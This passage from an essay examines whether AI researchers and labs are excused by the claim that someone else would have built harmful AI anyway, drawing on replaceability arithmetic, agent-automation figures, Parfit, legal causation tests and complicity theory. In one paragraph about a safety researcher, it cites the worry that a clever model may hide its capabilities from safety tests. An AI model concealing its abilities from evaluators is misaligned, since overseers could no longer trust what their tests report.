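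Which case applies depends on what a lab is short of. If it is short of people, its posts stay empty when candidates turn them down, and the excuse is weak. If it is short of computing power, a researcher who leaves frees up chips that colleagues can use the next day. OpenAI's September 2026 report *Research acceleration* gives a rare measurement of something similar. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of what had been freed. This is strong evidence that chips don't stand idle for long, but weaker evidence about progress, since researchers presumably had reasons to prefer the experiments they had to stop.

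A lab short of ideas is harder to describe, because who its researchers are matters more than how many it has. In Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an imaginary lab can run ten large experiments at a time. The best researcher would learn something useful from three of them, and a very good one from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much if they would all choose the same experiments. The essay also describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which researchers search for ideas independently, as Price's blindfolded men searched for apples. In that model, the value of one more researcher of the same quality falls exponentially as the number of researchers grows. Real researchers can divide up the work, so the value probably falls less steeply. Even so, the excuse that the work would have happened anyway is probably better for the typical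 employee of a large lab than for the few people who decide which experiments to run.

### Offers of a hundred million dollars

Employers will pay a lot for some of those few people. In 2025 Meta allegedly offered researchers at OpenAI pay packages of $100 million. Epoch AI estimates that star researchers at frontier labs earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues, who earn about a million dollars a year. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues used census records to track 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades. They found that the top 1% of those who publish from industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001.

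Meta's offers, like the billion-dollar one that Drago mentions, suggest but don't prove that it expected the next candidate to be much worse, because pay can differ enormously between people of nearly equal ability. Usain Bolt, for example, won the 100 metres at the London Olympics by 0.12 seconds, and most people can't name the runner who came second. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained that these pay gaps arise when one person's work reaches a huge market and several lesser workers can't together replace a better one. AI research meets both conditions, because hundreds of millions of people use the same few models and labs can run only a limited number of large experiments.

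A company could sensibly pay $100 million for a researcher who would move it forward by less than a day. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. A researcher would be worth an extra $100 million a year if they got 0.25% more out of that spending than the next candidate would. If better methods halve the computing needed for the same performance every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the field as a whole gains 0.25% in about 21 hours.

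Companies also pay for things that add nothing to the world's progress, such as finishing slightly ahead of a rival. A researcher who changes employers brings knowledge of expensive experiments that the new employer would otherwise have to repeat, which helps it catch up on discoveries already made. Epoch AI adds that many of these people manage teams, so their pay partly reflects what the team does, and that companies may misjudge how much researchers differ.

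The offers are therefore good evidence that companies don't regard their best staff as interchangeable, but we can't infer much from them about how much later AI would arrive without those people. The effect could still be large, because a company would also make an enormous offer to someone whose work was worth months of progress, and that offer would probably be less than the work was worth to the company.

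### Fifty minutes

The formula and the working figure of three months are enough for a rough estimate of what an average researcher adds. Suppose a lab has moved the frontier forward by three months, has 500 researchers who share the credit equally, and could replace any one of them with someone who would do 80% as well. Three months is about 2,190 hours. Then

2,190 hours / 500 = 4.4 hours for each researcher

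4.4 hours × (1 − 0.8) = 0.88 hours, or about 53 minutes

So the average researcher has brought AI forward by about 50 minutes. Hinton's week or two is about 200 to 400 times as long. The result assumes that the replacement would otherwise have done nothing to speed up AI, and it changes considerably under other assumptions.

| What would have happened otherwise | Difference made |
|---|---|
| The replacement does 95% as well; without the job, leaves AI | 13 minutes |
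| The replacement does 80% as well; without the job, leaves AI | 53 minutes |
| Nobody fills the post | 4.4 hours |
| The replacement does 80% as well; without the job, does equally good work in a new post at another lab | 4.4 hours |

In the last row, the replacement's work cancels out because the field gets it either way. A researcher who joins while every lab is still expanding may be in this position, since the candidate she beats will find a job at another lab. Contrary to a common assumption, a crowded field doesn't make people replaceable if it is crowded because labs want to hire everybody.

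The figure also grows with the lab's contribution. If the lab introduced a method that would otherwise have arrived three years later, the figure rises from 53 minutes to about ten and a half hours.

The equal division among 500 people is the least realistic part of the example. If ten of them instead did half the work, each of the ten brought AI forward by about four and a half days, ignoring replacements, and each of the other 490 by a little over two hours. People who contribute that much are also likely to be harder to replace. If a substitute for one of the ten would do only 40% as well, while a substitute for anyone else would still do 80% as well, then each of the ten makes a difference of 2.7 days and each of the others 27 minutes. The average across the lab doubles to 105 minutes, though hardly anyone is close to it. The lab's total contribution is the same, and 490 of its 500 researchers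 are as replaceable as before.

The transformer is a more extreme case. If it would have arrived even one year later without its eight authors, an equal share of the delay is about a month and a half each, more than a thousand times the 53 minutes. These eight stand out only because their idea worked. Most people trying ideas in 2017 made far less difference, and few of them could have known in advance which group they belonged to. A young researcher who can't tell whether she will be one of the ten should use the average when she decides whether to join, since it includes her small chance of making a large difference. Someone who has spent ten years monitoring a lab's equipment has a better idea of where she stands and can reasonably use the lower figure.

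Dividing the credit assumes that contributions add up, and often they don't. OpenAI says its research needs people to design improvements, build the software to test them at scale, and catch the bugs, and that a failure at any stage can hold up everything else. If losing any one of five people would make a project fail, each of them could truthfully claim the whole result until someone finds a substitute. How long that takes may then matter more than how good the substitute is.

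### When the replacement is a machine

A lab that loses a researcher may no longer need to hire another person. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. In November it published estimates of how often its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, completed the tasks researchers gave them without anyone stepping in. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

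Part of the increase may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, since the mix of tasks changed during those months. Success also varied widely around the average. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of the complex jobs that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Someone who mostly monitors training runs is easier to replace than a year ago.

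OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. If they meant it, many of OpenAI's own staff think a team with agents and 60% of its people would do at least as well as the full team without agents. But the question was hypothetical, and people might give up fewer colleagues if the cuts were real.

People still make most of the choices. According to OpenAI's September report, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed needed at least one human intervention. In interviews for the November report, researchers complained about the agents' judgment. They said the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights into the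 early training of GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

Automation can make a researcher easier to replace while also increasing the effect of her work. If agents do the routine parts of a project, the person who decides what they should work on affects more research. There is some evidence that the total amount of research is growing. The Rundown AI reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration, though it had no controlled experiment to confirm this.

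The lab of 500 shows how the two effects balance. If its people, with the help of agents, move the frontier forward 1.9 times as far as before, each one's share rises from 4.4 hours to 8.3. A replacement who does 80% as well would then leave a difference of 100 minutes. The difference would fall back to 53 minutes if the replacement, whether a person or a machine, did nearly 90% as well. A replacement that good seems likely for people who mostly write routine code or watch over training runs. The difference may have grown for those who choose the experiments, because agents have multiplied the work that follows from each choice but can't yet choose reliably themselves. This could change quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

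Labs may become harder to replace even as most of their employees become easier to replace. Epoch AI thinks the companies with the most computing power can run more of the best agents on their own research, which may widen their lead over poorer rivals within a few years. An engineer at such a company would then have a stronger case than ever that the work would go on without her, but the company could no longer say that a rival was only a few months behind.

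## Causing a harm that would have happened anyway

Suppose that a company builds an AI system that does great harm, and that a rival would have built much the same system if the company hadn't. The evidence on rediscovery rarely supports assuming so much about the rival, but the assumption isolates the moral question of whether the company did anything wrong. The company could defend itself as Tony Blair defended British arms exports in July 2002, when he was prime minister. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* quotes him as saying that closing the country's defence industry would mean that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply".

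A leading philosophical theory of harm seems to support him. According to the counterfactual comparative account, as stated in *Harm* (Hanna 2015), an event is harmful overall for a person if and only if that person would have been better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur, meaning the one that otherwise differs least from ours. The account works well in ordinary cases. A thief who takes £50 from a woman's purse harms her because she would otherwise have had £50 more. But if a second thief would have taken the same £50 a moment later, she would have been no better off without the first theft, so on this account the first thief hasn't harmed her. By the same reasoning, a company hasn't harmed anyone if its rival's system would have hurt the same people just as badly.

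Butterflies and Wheels replies with the example of a mugging. A group of young men meets an old man who is alone, and they are determined that one of them will rob him. The one who does it is surely to blame, though the others would have done it in his place. This intuition is strong, but the article also claims that even people who judge acts by their consequences must condemn the robbery, because it has a bad consequence. That conclusion is premature, because the dispute is about whether the robbery made anything worse than it would otherwise have been.

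### Two gunmen, or one with a backup

In a case of overdetermination, for example, two gunmen shoot a man at the same instant, and either bullet would have killed him. In a case of preemption, one gunman shoots the man, and a second, who was ready to fire if the first lost his nerve, never does.

On the counterfactual account, nobody harms the victim in either case. Without the first gunman's bullet, he would still have died, either from the other bullet already in the air or from the one the backup would have fired. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, reports that this difficulty has led some philosophers to suggest abandoning the account, and perhaps even the notion of harm. Others have tried to repair the account. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, argues that only some of the alternatives to an act are relevant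 to judging it. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a version of a rival theory, that an event harms people if it causes them to be worse off, whether or not something else would have done so.

Few research advances resemble the two simultaneous shots. The variational autoencoder, which two teams developed independently, comes closest. More often one team publishes, and anyone who might have had the idea later reads about it instead. This is preemption, but the backup is much less reliable than the man on the roof, because the rival would have acted later and might never have acted at all.

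So even the counterfactual account doesn't fully clear most researchers. Suppose that H is the harm a discovery does, and q is the chance that somebody else would have made it promptly and with equally bad results. If the harm would otherwise not have happened at all, the harm that the discoverer should expect to add is

(1 − q) × H

If a discovery causes 1,000 deaths (H) and there was a 90% chance (q) that someone else would have made it anyway, the discoverer should expect to add 100 deaths, so "Somebody else would probably have done it" is a poor defence. This calculation also leaves out any harm caused by the discovery coming earlier than it otherwise would have. The expected added harm is zero only if someone else was certain to make the discovery just as soon and with the same results.

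There may be no definite answer to what the backup would have done. Peet and Pitcovski (2022) argue in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* that if physical processes involve chance, then on the usual approach to counterfactuals the value of any event for a person could lie anywhere from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. They think this approach can avoid that result only by ignoring unusual scenarios. That might be reasonable for a bullet in flight, but it is harder to say which scenarios are unusual when the question is whether a stranger would have had an idea in 2019.

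### Harm that people do together

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known answer to this excuse in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984). He imagined two people who shoot and kill him at the same moment. Neither makes things worse for him, given what the other does, but he thought it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. The mistake, he argued, is to consider only the effects of each act alone. An act that harms no one may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He limited the set to the acts of the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, so that it would not include innocent bystanders.

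This works well for the two simultaneous gunmen and less well for research. The man on the roof never fired, so it is unclear which of his acts belongs in the set. Perhaps climbing up there with a rifle does, since the victim would have lived if neither man had been willing to shoot. By that reasoning, a lab that dropped its plan for a dangerous system when a rival finished first would share in the harm. If the backup is someone who would have had the idea two years later, that person has not yet done anything that could belong in the set. Others have since tried to turn Parfit's suggestion into a full theory of harm, and *Plural harm* (2023) argues that the best-known version is fatally flawed.

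The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson rejected the suggestion altogether. *Which Effects?* (Jackson, 1997) argues that consequentialists, who judge acts by how good or bad their results are, should look only at the effects of each particular act, which Parfit had called a mistake. Parfit had already changed his mind. In an unpublished draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he wrote that the mistake had been his own and that "we never need to appeal to these effects", meaning the effects of what several people do together. He said he owed much to an earlier paper of Jackson's on group morality, which pointed out that two people together can have an alternative that neither has alone. The two gunmen acted wrongly as a pair, because together they could have spared the victim, but neither shot was wrong because of its effects, since neither gunman could have spared him alone.

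One could object that Jackson's view of consequentialism is too narrow, since a consequentialist can judge groups of acts as well as single ones, as Parfit allows in the draft. But a member of the group can't work out what he should do from a judgment on the group. A gunman who learns that the pair is acting wrongly still can't save the victim by lowering his own rifle.

Parfit still wanted to explain why the gunmen are to blame. He called an act objectively wrong if people ought not to do it if they knew all the relevant facts, and subjectively wrong if they ought not to do it given what they have reason to believe. If neither gunman knows about the other, each has every reason to think he is about to end a life. Both have attempted murder, and Parfit saw no injustice in punishing each as severely as a successful murderer. He didn't think blame could depend on luck, including whether a backup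 happened to exist.

The harder case is one where each gunman knows that the other will fire, and fires only for that reason. AI companies often describe their own position in this way. Parfit's answer depends on how the gunmen came to be so sure:

- If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because his agreement made it likely that the other would shoot.
- If they made no agreement but there is even a slight chance that the other will hold back, each ought to hold back too. This can't make things worse, and it may save a life.
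- If each is certain that the other will fire, everything depends on why he fires. Wanting to shield the other from sole responsibility for the death is one possible motive, and obeying orders is another.

The chapter *Overdetermination and Obligation* argues against Parfit's original view. It suggests that when a harm would have happened anyway, the intentions of the people who act determine whether the act is permissible.

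AI companies rarely make agreements to race, but they do influence one another. If Hinton is right that OpenAI left Google no choice but to release a chatbot, OpenAI could not fairly excuse its own release by pointing to the competition that followed. A company that is certain its rivals will go ahead should ask how much its own actions have contributed to that certainty. Parfit's advice to hold back also assumes that doing so has no downside. If holding back would hand the work to somebody more reckless, or just mean giving up a good salary, the case for it is weaker.

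### Counting causes without counting differences

Another answer to the excuse is that a person can cause a harm that would have happened without them. Courts in English-speaking countries usually ask whether the victim would have suffered the harm "but for" what the defendant did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, they drop or modify this test when two fires burn down a house and either alone would have been enough, because the test gives the absurd result that neither fire caused the damage.

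The legal scholars Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the basis for a better test in 1959. Richard Wright, a law professor in Chicago, later extended it and called it the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Wright explains in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001) that a condition contributed to a result if it belonged to some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result but would not have been enough without it.

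To apply this to the two simultaneous gunmen, we can list facts that were enough for the victim to die, leaving out the second bullet. The list includes the first bullet heading for the victim's head, and the victim being alive and unprotected in its path. Without the first bullet, the remaining facts would not be enough, so the first gunman caused the death. The same reasoning with the second bullet shows that the second gunman also caused it.

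In the case of the man on the roof, the list containing the first gunman's bullet is again complete. A list for the backup would need a bullet from his rifle, and there was none, so he didn't cause the death, though he would have in other circumstances. Wright uses the example of a fire that reaches a house after an earlier fire has burned it down. The later fire was hot enough to destroy the house, but a necessary condition was missing because the house was no longer standing.

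A company that builds a harmful AI system before its rivals is like the first fire. It can't deny that it caused the harm by pointing to projects that would have caused it later. Wright's version of the test also covers the company's employees. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a New York case from 1904, 26 mill owners each let a small amount of sewage into a creek. No discharge would have done damage alone, but together they made a stench that ruined the use of a property downstream. If any 20 discharges were enough to cause the harm and 19 were not, each owner's discharge was a necessary part of a set of 20 that was enough. Likewise, if any 400 of a lab's 500 researchers could have built a system, each of the 500 whose work went into it helped to cause it. Hart and Honoré's test didn't cover such cases, because they seem to have assumed that a cause had to be either necessary or sufficient independently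 of competing causes.

But the test counts many people as causes. Wright accepts a contribution "no matter how minimal", and he drops the restrictions Hart and Honoré used to exclude remote conditions, such as an assassin's great-grandmother having had a child. By this standard, people who bought graphics cards to play video games helped to cause AlexNet, because their money paid for the development of the chips Krizhevsky used, though nobody would blame them for what AI does. Wright treats causal contribution as a factual question, separate from how far a person's responsibility should extend.

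Another proposal keeps the but-for test but describes the harm more precisely. Without the first gunman's bullet, the victim would have died with one wound instead of two, which is a slightly different death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that descriptions detailed enough to handle every case would make everything a cause of everything else.

Parfit thought the dispute about causes was morally irrelevant. In his view killing is wrong only if it shortens a life, so it doesn't matter which of the two gunmen killed the victim, or whether both did. People who rely on causal tests think that what a person causes matters morally, even if it would have happened anyway. If they are right, an AI developer can be answerable for a disaster that replacing that developer would not have prevented. If only the difference a person makes matters, the NESS test correctly identifies the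 causes of the disaster, but they have no moral importance.

### Responsibility without an alternative

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that, contrary to what many people think, someone can be responsible for what they couldn't have avoided. He used stories in which a backup would have made the person act but was never needed. *The Inevitable* (Fischer and Ravizza 1992) gives an example. Sam plans to murder a mayor because he hates the mayor's taxes. His friend Jack likes the plan but fears that Sam will waver, so he secretly puts a device in Sam's brain that will make him go through with it if he hesitates. Sam shoots the mayor for his own reasons, without hesitating, and the device does nothing. Sam seems fully to blame, even though he could not have done otherwise.

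Fischer and Ravizza extend this from actions to their outcomes, as they first did in *Responsibility and Inevitability* in 1991. Sam couldn't have prevented the mayor from being shot, but he is responsible for it. They contrast him with Joan, who sees a missile that someone else has launched at Washington. She can't stop it from hitting the city, but she deflects it towards a less crowded district. She is responsible for which district it hits, but not for the bombing of Washington.

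The outcome was inevitable for both Sam and Joan, so Fischer and Ravizza need another way to distinguish them. They ask whether the person acted from ordinary reasoning, which could have responded to a good reason to do otherwise. They also ask whether the outcome would still have followed if the person had acted differently, leaving out anything that could have intervened but didn't. Jack's device never switched on, so they leave it out, and without it the mayor would have lived if Sam hadn't fired. They include Elizabeth's missile because she did launch it, and Washington would have been bombed whatever Joan did.

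People who say that AI is inevitable are in effect comparing themselves with Joan. Barnett and colleagues' image of a stream running down a valley suggests a process that is already under way and needs no further decisions. But if one lab stopped work, people at another lab would have to decide to build the system, hire staff and pay for the chips. Until they have done so, the developer's position is closer to Sam's.

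The comparison with Joan is better when a rival has nearly finished. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI was about a week away from releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, which was roughly as capable, and neither company needed the other's model to finish its own. Their case is more like a third story, in which two assassins, Charlie and Betty, shoot a president at the same moment. Fischer and Ravizza hold both at least partly responsible. They argue that if Betty's presence cleared Charlie, his would clear her too, and nobody would be even partly responsible for the president's death. They don't work out the theory for such cases, but they suggest leaving out the other assassin's shot when judging each one, in much the same way.

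A defender of the excuse could fairly object that Fischer and Ravizza reach their conclusion by leaving out the facts the excuse relies on. Their main justification for the method is that it fits most people's judgments about cases such as Sam's and Joan's. They also admit that the method is vague in borderline cases. A rival that has bought its chips and begun training a model is one such case, somewhere between a missile in flight and a device that hasn't switched on.

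They also hold that someone isn't responsible for an outcome if their only reason for bringing it about was the belief that it couldn't be prevented. This might excuse an engineer who would have refused to work on AI but joined a lab purely because AI was coming anyway. Few people are likely to qualify. Hinton worked on neural networks because he found them interesting and expected them to do good, Barnett and colleagues look forward to cures and abundance, and most engineers also want the salary. These people would have reason to do the work even if AI weren't inevitable, so inevitability can't be their only reason.

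### What a court would make them pay

Courts have decided such cases for more than a century, with real losses at stake, so their decisions are a useful check on philosophers' intuitions. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920) and *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), two fires joined and destroyed the plaintiff's property. The railways could not avoid liability by arguing that the other fire might have destroyed it alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes liability as universal when two culpable people each do enough to cause the harm, and almost universal when the other cause is natural. When one fire arrives first and does the damage, only the person who set that fire is liable.

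A defendant may owe less for a harm that would have happened anyway. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric Co.* (1932), a 14-year-old boy lost his balance high on a bridge in Berlin, New Hampshire, grabbed an electric wire to save himself, and died from the shock. According to Quimbee's summary of the case, the company knew boys played there and usually shut off the current during the day, but not always. The New Hampshire Supreme Court allowed the claim to go to a jury but held that the jury had to consider what would have happened if the wire had carried no current. If the boy would have fallen to his death, the company owed nothing for the loss of his life, though it might owe something for any pain from the shock. If he would have survived with severe injuries, the company owed only what his life and earnings would have been worth in that condition.

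The examples of the fires and the bridge are consistent, but the excuse combines two separate questions: whether a person is responsible for a harm, and how much that person owes for it. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction, treating legal responsibility as a condition of liability to pay or to be punished, though some lawyers use "responsibility" and "liability" interchangeably. The current killed the boy, even though he was about to fall. But compensation is supposed to put victims where they would otherwise have been, and he would still have fallen without the current, so less is owed for his death.

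This seems to partly support the excuse, since an AI company could admit that it caused a disaster and still ask for reduced liability because the disaster was coming anyway. But Wright (2003), in *Legal Responsibility*, calls this the "no-worse-off" limitation and restricts it to harm that would have occurred without any wrongful conduct. In *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability*, Wright adds that this means wrongful conduct by anyone. The limitation could therefore cover the boy's accidental fall, but not a fire that a second arsonist would have set.

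If Wright is correct, most people who would like to reduce their responsibility by arguing that the harm would have happened anyway can't do so. If it is wrong for a developer to release an AI system it knows to be dangerous, a rival who knew the same facts would also have acted wrongly by releasing it, so the developer can't use the rival to reduce its own responsibility. If the release isn't wrong, because the benefits justify the risk, the developer already has a good defence and doesn't need the excuse. The excuse would apply only in a few other cases, such as when a developer knew about a danger and the rival, through no fault of its own, did not.

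The limit has a practical purpose. If wrongful backups counted, two arsonists could each avoid paying by pointing to the other's fire, and the owner of the house would get nothing. But this purpose is also a reason to be careful about drawing moral conclusions from the law. Some legal theorists think that courts make people pay mainly to discourage future harm, and a rule that discourages arson is worth having whether or not a particular arsonist made a difference. A consequentialist can approve of the decisions about the fires for that reason alone.

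### Why refuse if it changes nothing?

A defender of AI work can accept nearly everything these answers establish. Imagine a researcher who has an offer from a frontier lab. She agrees that if the lab's system does harm, she will have helped to cause it, she will be responsible, and people may fairly blame her. But these points concern how others should judge her afterwards, and she has to decide what to do now. If somebody equally good would do the same work on the same day, nobody would be better off if she said no, so a consequentialist would say she has no reason to refuse.

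This is the defender's best reply, and neither the causal tests nor Frankfurt's argument refutes it. Someone who thinks taking part in certain kinds of harm is wrong in itself can reject it, as most people would reject the mugger's excuse. But a consequentialist who accepts the reply still has to show that refusing would change nothing. Two of the five mistakes Parfit identified are treating very small chances and very small effects as though they were zero.

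His example of small chances is a nuclear reactor with many parts, each with a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing and causing a catastrophe. An engineer who ignored every chance that small would be making a terrible mistake, because with many parts in many reactors, the risk is soon taken a million times. Even a single risk that small matters if the stakes are high enough. If one researcher's decision raises the chance of a disaster that would kill all eight billion people by one in a million, it adds 8,000 expected deaths.

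The 1988 draft explains how to choose when the facts are uncertain. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, the water is rising, and nobody knows which shaft. Closing one floodgate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B, and closing another does the reverse. Closing a third saves nine wherever they are. A rescuer who thinks the shafts equally likely ought to close the third gate, even though one of the other gates would save all ten. The choice depends on the value of each possible result multiplied by its chance. So the researcher can't settle the matter by deciding that someone else would most likely have done the work and ignoring the other possibilities.

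Parfit imagined many wounded men lying thirsty in a desert, and many helpers who each have a pint of water. Each helper can pour the pint into a cart that will take the water to the men to share. If there are a thousand men, one pint gives each of them a thousandth of a pint, which none of them will notice. But if every helper concluded that a single pint made no difference, the men would get nothing. A small effect on each of many people can be large in total. If the average researcher brings AI forward by some 50 minutes, as in the earlier example of a lab with 500 researchers, and this affects eight billion people, the change comes to about 800,000 person-years. Whether that is good or bad depends on what people would have done with the time.

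Some people deny that effects too small to notice can make an act wrong. Parfit tested this with a thousand torturers who each turn up the pain of a thousand victims by an amount nobody can feel. Many people would say that the torturers do wrong together. Parfit thought that a visitor who presses a button once, on a day when nobody else is at work, does wrong too, though many would disagree. He imagined that the machines were already half-way up, and asked whether it could matter if other torturers or a flash of lightning had raised them, since the victims would suffer the same either way. Courts care whether a backup cause is a wrongdoer or an accident, but Parfit thought this made no difference to what someone ought to do.

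The draft also adds that a helper has no reason to pour a pint into a full water cart, since it would run over the side, but that every pint helps a little if the cart is never full. This helps to show when the excuse works. A lab with a fixed number of posts and a queue of equally good candidates is like the full cart, while a lab that would hire every able person it could find is like the cart with room. It can be hard to tell from outside which kind of lab has made the offer. If a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that her work would be extra, she should count a fifth of its effect, even if she is certain that the other four-fifths would have happened without her.

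The same arithmetic applies to benefits. If she expects AI to save more lives than it takes, a small chance of speeding up the cures also counts, and by consequentialist standards it gives her a reason to take the job.

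## Complicity without making a difference

Complicity is responsibility for a wrong that others commit, based on knowingly taking part in it or contributing to it. A researcher could still be complicit in what her lab does even if she has worked out that it would do the same without her. Some philosophers think joining in is enough to make her complicit. Others think she is complicit only if she helped, whether or not the lab needed her help. They also disagree about how much less blame she deserves when somebody else could have taken her place.

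### The crews over Dresden

In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) argues that anyone who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for it in some form. His main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in February 1945. As Levine describes it in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, 8,000 men in a thousand planes killed about 35,000 civilians and did nothing to hasten victory. (Historians have since lowered the number of dead to about 25,000.) Just as many people would have died if one plane had stayed home, so each man could say that he made no difference. If only people who make a difference are responsible, none of the 8,000 was responsible for the firestorm.

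Kutz thinks they all were, "independently of the actual difference" each of them made. A crewman's participatory intention, meaning his intention to do his part in what the group is doing, connects him to the raid. How other people should respond depends on his position and theirs. Levine wouldn't accuse a single crewman of homicide, but he would think badly of one who didn't care what had happened because the raid would have gone ahead without him. A crewman ought to feel regret and examine his own part, which nobody would ask of a man who spent the war in Iowa.

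The example is less decisive than it looks. Under Wright's legal test, each crew helped to cause the firestorm even if it made no difference. Lepora and Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), also doubt that the crews made no difference, since one plane's bombs usually kill some people who would have survived the other planes' bombs.

Kutz's principle also applies only to people who take part in a group. Levine mentions the motorway around Washington, where nearly everyone drives too fast and at least one person dies each day, though no single driver makes the road more dangerous. It is unclear whether those drivers are acting together. The staff of one AI lab clearly are, but rival labs have no common project, and the excuse that someone else would have done it usually refers to the rivals. So under the principle, an engineer can be answerable for what her employer does, but hardly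 for the race between companies.

### The burglar's tools and the arms dealer

Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that nobody can be complicit in a wrong without contributing to it causally. The people who commit the wrong, the principals, act on the world directly, and accomplices act on it through them. A man who hires a hitman causes a death, but the hitman does the killing. Someone who lends tools to a burglar is complicit if the tools helped, even if the burglar could have got in without them. If the tools didn't help, lending them may still be wrong, but only as a failed attempt at complicity.

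The lender can object that a burglary would have happened either way. Gardner answers by discussing an arms dealer who says that somebody else would make the same sales, which is also how Blair defended British arms exports. The dealer's sales prevent a competitor's, but Gardner denies that the two simply cancel out. The dealer has to justify the sales he made, and he can appeal to the ones he prevented only if he sold in order to prevent them, when in fact he sold for the money.

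By this reasoning, an engineer whose hiring kept a more reckless engineer out of a lab can try to defend herself on that ground only if that was why she joined, not if she joined for the salary.

This seems to explain why the dealer's excuse sounds so lame. It won't persuade a consequentialist, who will ask what good stopping would do. Gardner also starts from a trade that most readers already think needs justification.

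### Grading complicity

In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of their book, Lepora and Goodin distinguish accomplices from co-principals, who commit a wrong together and each bear full responsibility for it. To be complicit, a person must at least contribute voluntarily to someone else's act, knowing that they are contributing and that the act is wrong. Culpable ignorance counts as knowledge. An accomplice doesn't have to join in, and they criticise Kutz for blurring the distinction between contributing and joining in. For example, a householder who gives money to a Boy Scout contributes to the troop's project without becoming a member.

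Lepora and Goodin also judge a contribution by what people could expect beforehand. A back-up assassin who never needs to fire causes nothing under Wright's test. But the first assassin's gun might have jammed, so they call her role "potentially essential" and count it as a contribution. This makes it harder for people to escape blame on the grounds that their help turned out not to be needed.

Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes their measure of blame as a formula:

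blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness is how bad the principal wrong is. Responsibility depends on acting voluntarily and on the two kinds of knowledge. If any of these is missing, responsibility is zero, and so is blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but isn't to blame. Contribution depends partly on how close the act comes to the wrong, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether the person helped make the plan or only followed it.

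The most important of these for the excuse is centrality. To work it out, one lists the ways the wrong could come about, weights each by its probability, and finds the share in which the person's act is necessary:

centrality = probability of the ways that need the act / probability of all the ways

If there is a 20% chance that a lab will build a dangerous system, and one percentage point of that depends on one researcher, her centrality is 5%. A researcher who is easy to replace has low centrality, so the excuse reduces her blame without removing it. The second half of the formula doesn't include contribution, so being replaceable reduces blame less for someone who shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

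The formula works better as a list of things to consider, and putting real numbers into it would be a mistake. Its second half leaves out badness, so sharing a shoplifter's purpose would add as much blame as sharing a murderer's, unless the score for purpose already reflects how bad the purpose is.

### Four people and one lab

Suppose a frontier lab wrongly releases a system that could kill a great many people, and four people's work helped make the release possible.

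The first works on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a very large amount of text. She has heard the warnings and could find another job, so her responsibility is high. Her work goes directly into the system, and if she helps decide how the lab trains it, she is one of the planners. Lepora and Goodin describe two scientists working on a nuclear bomb, one who helps form the plan and another who does technical work to order, purely for pay. They consider both complicit, but in very different roles. If building the system is itself wrong, she is more than an accomplice, because she is one of the people building it.

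The second is a safety researcher at the same lab, who probably understands the danger best. If her work only makes the system safer, it doesn't contribute to the wrong. But if the lab won't release a model until it passes her tests, a pass is one of the last steps before release, and late steps count for more. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a clever model may hide what it can do. If he is right, she may be giving assurances that her tests can't support. Lepora and Goodin allow that contributing to a wrong can be right on balance, but they would still want her to admit that she is contributing, whatever her intentions.

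The third is an academic who published a useful method years ago and has never worked for a lab. Reagle describes a similar case, in which a researcher improves a facial recognition algorithm. She contributes to the harm others later do with it, but may not be to blame. If every large model uses the academic's method, and nobody else would have found it soon, his contribution could be the greatest of the four. He also can't take it back. But many other people had to make choices before his method could hurt anyone, and he may have had no idea where it would lead.

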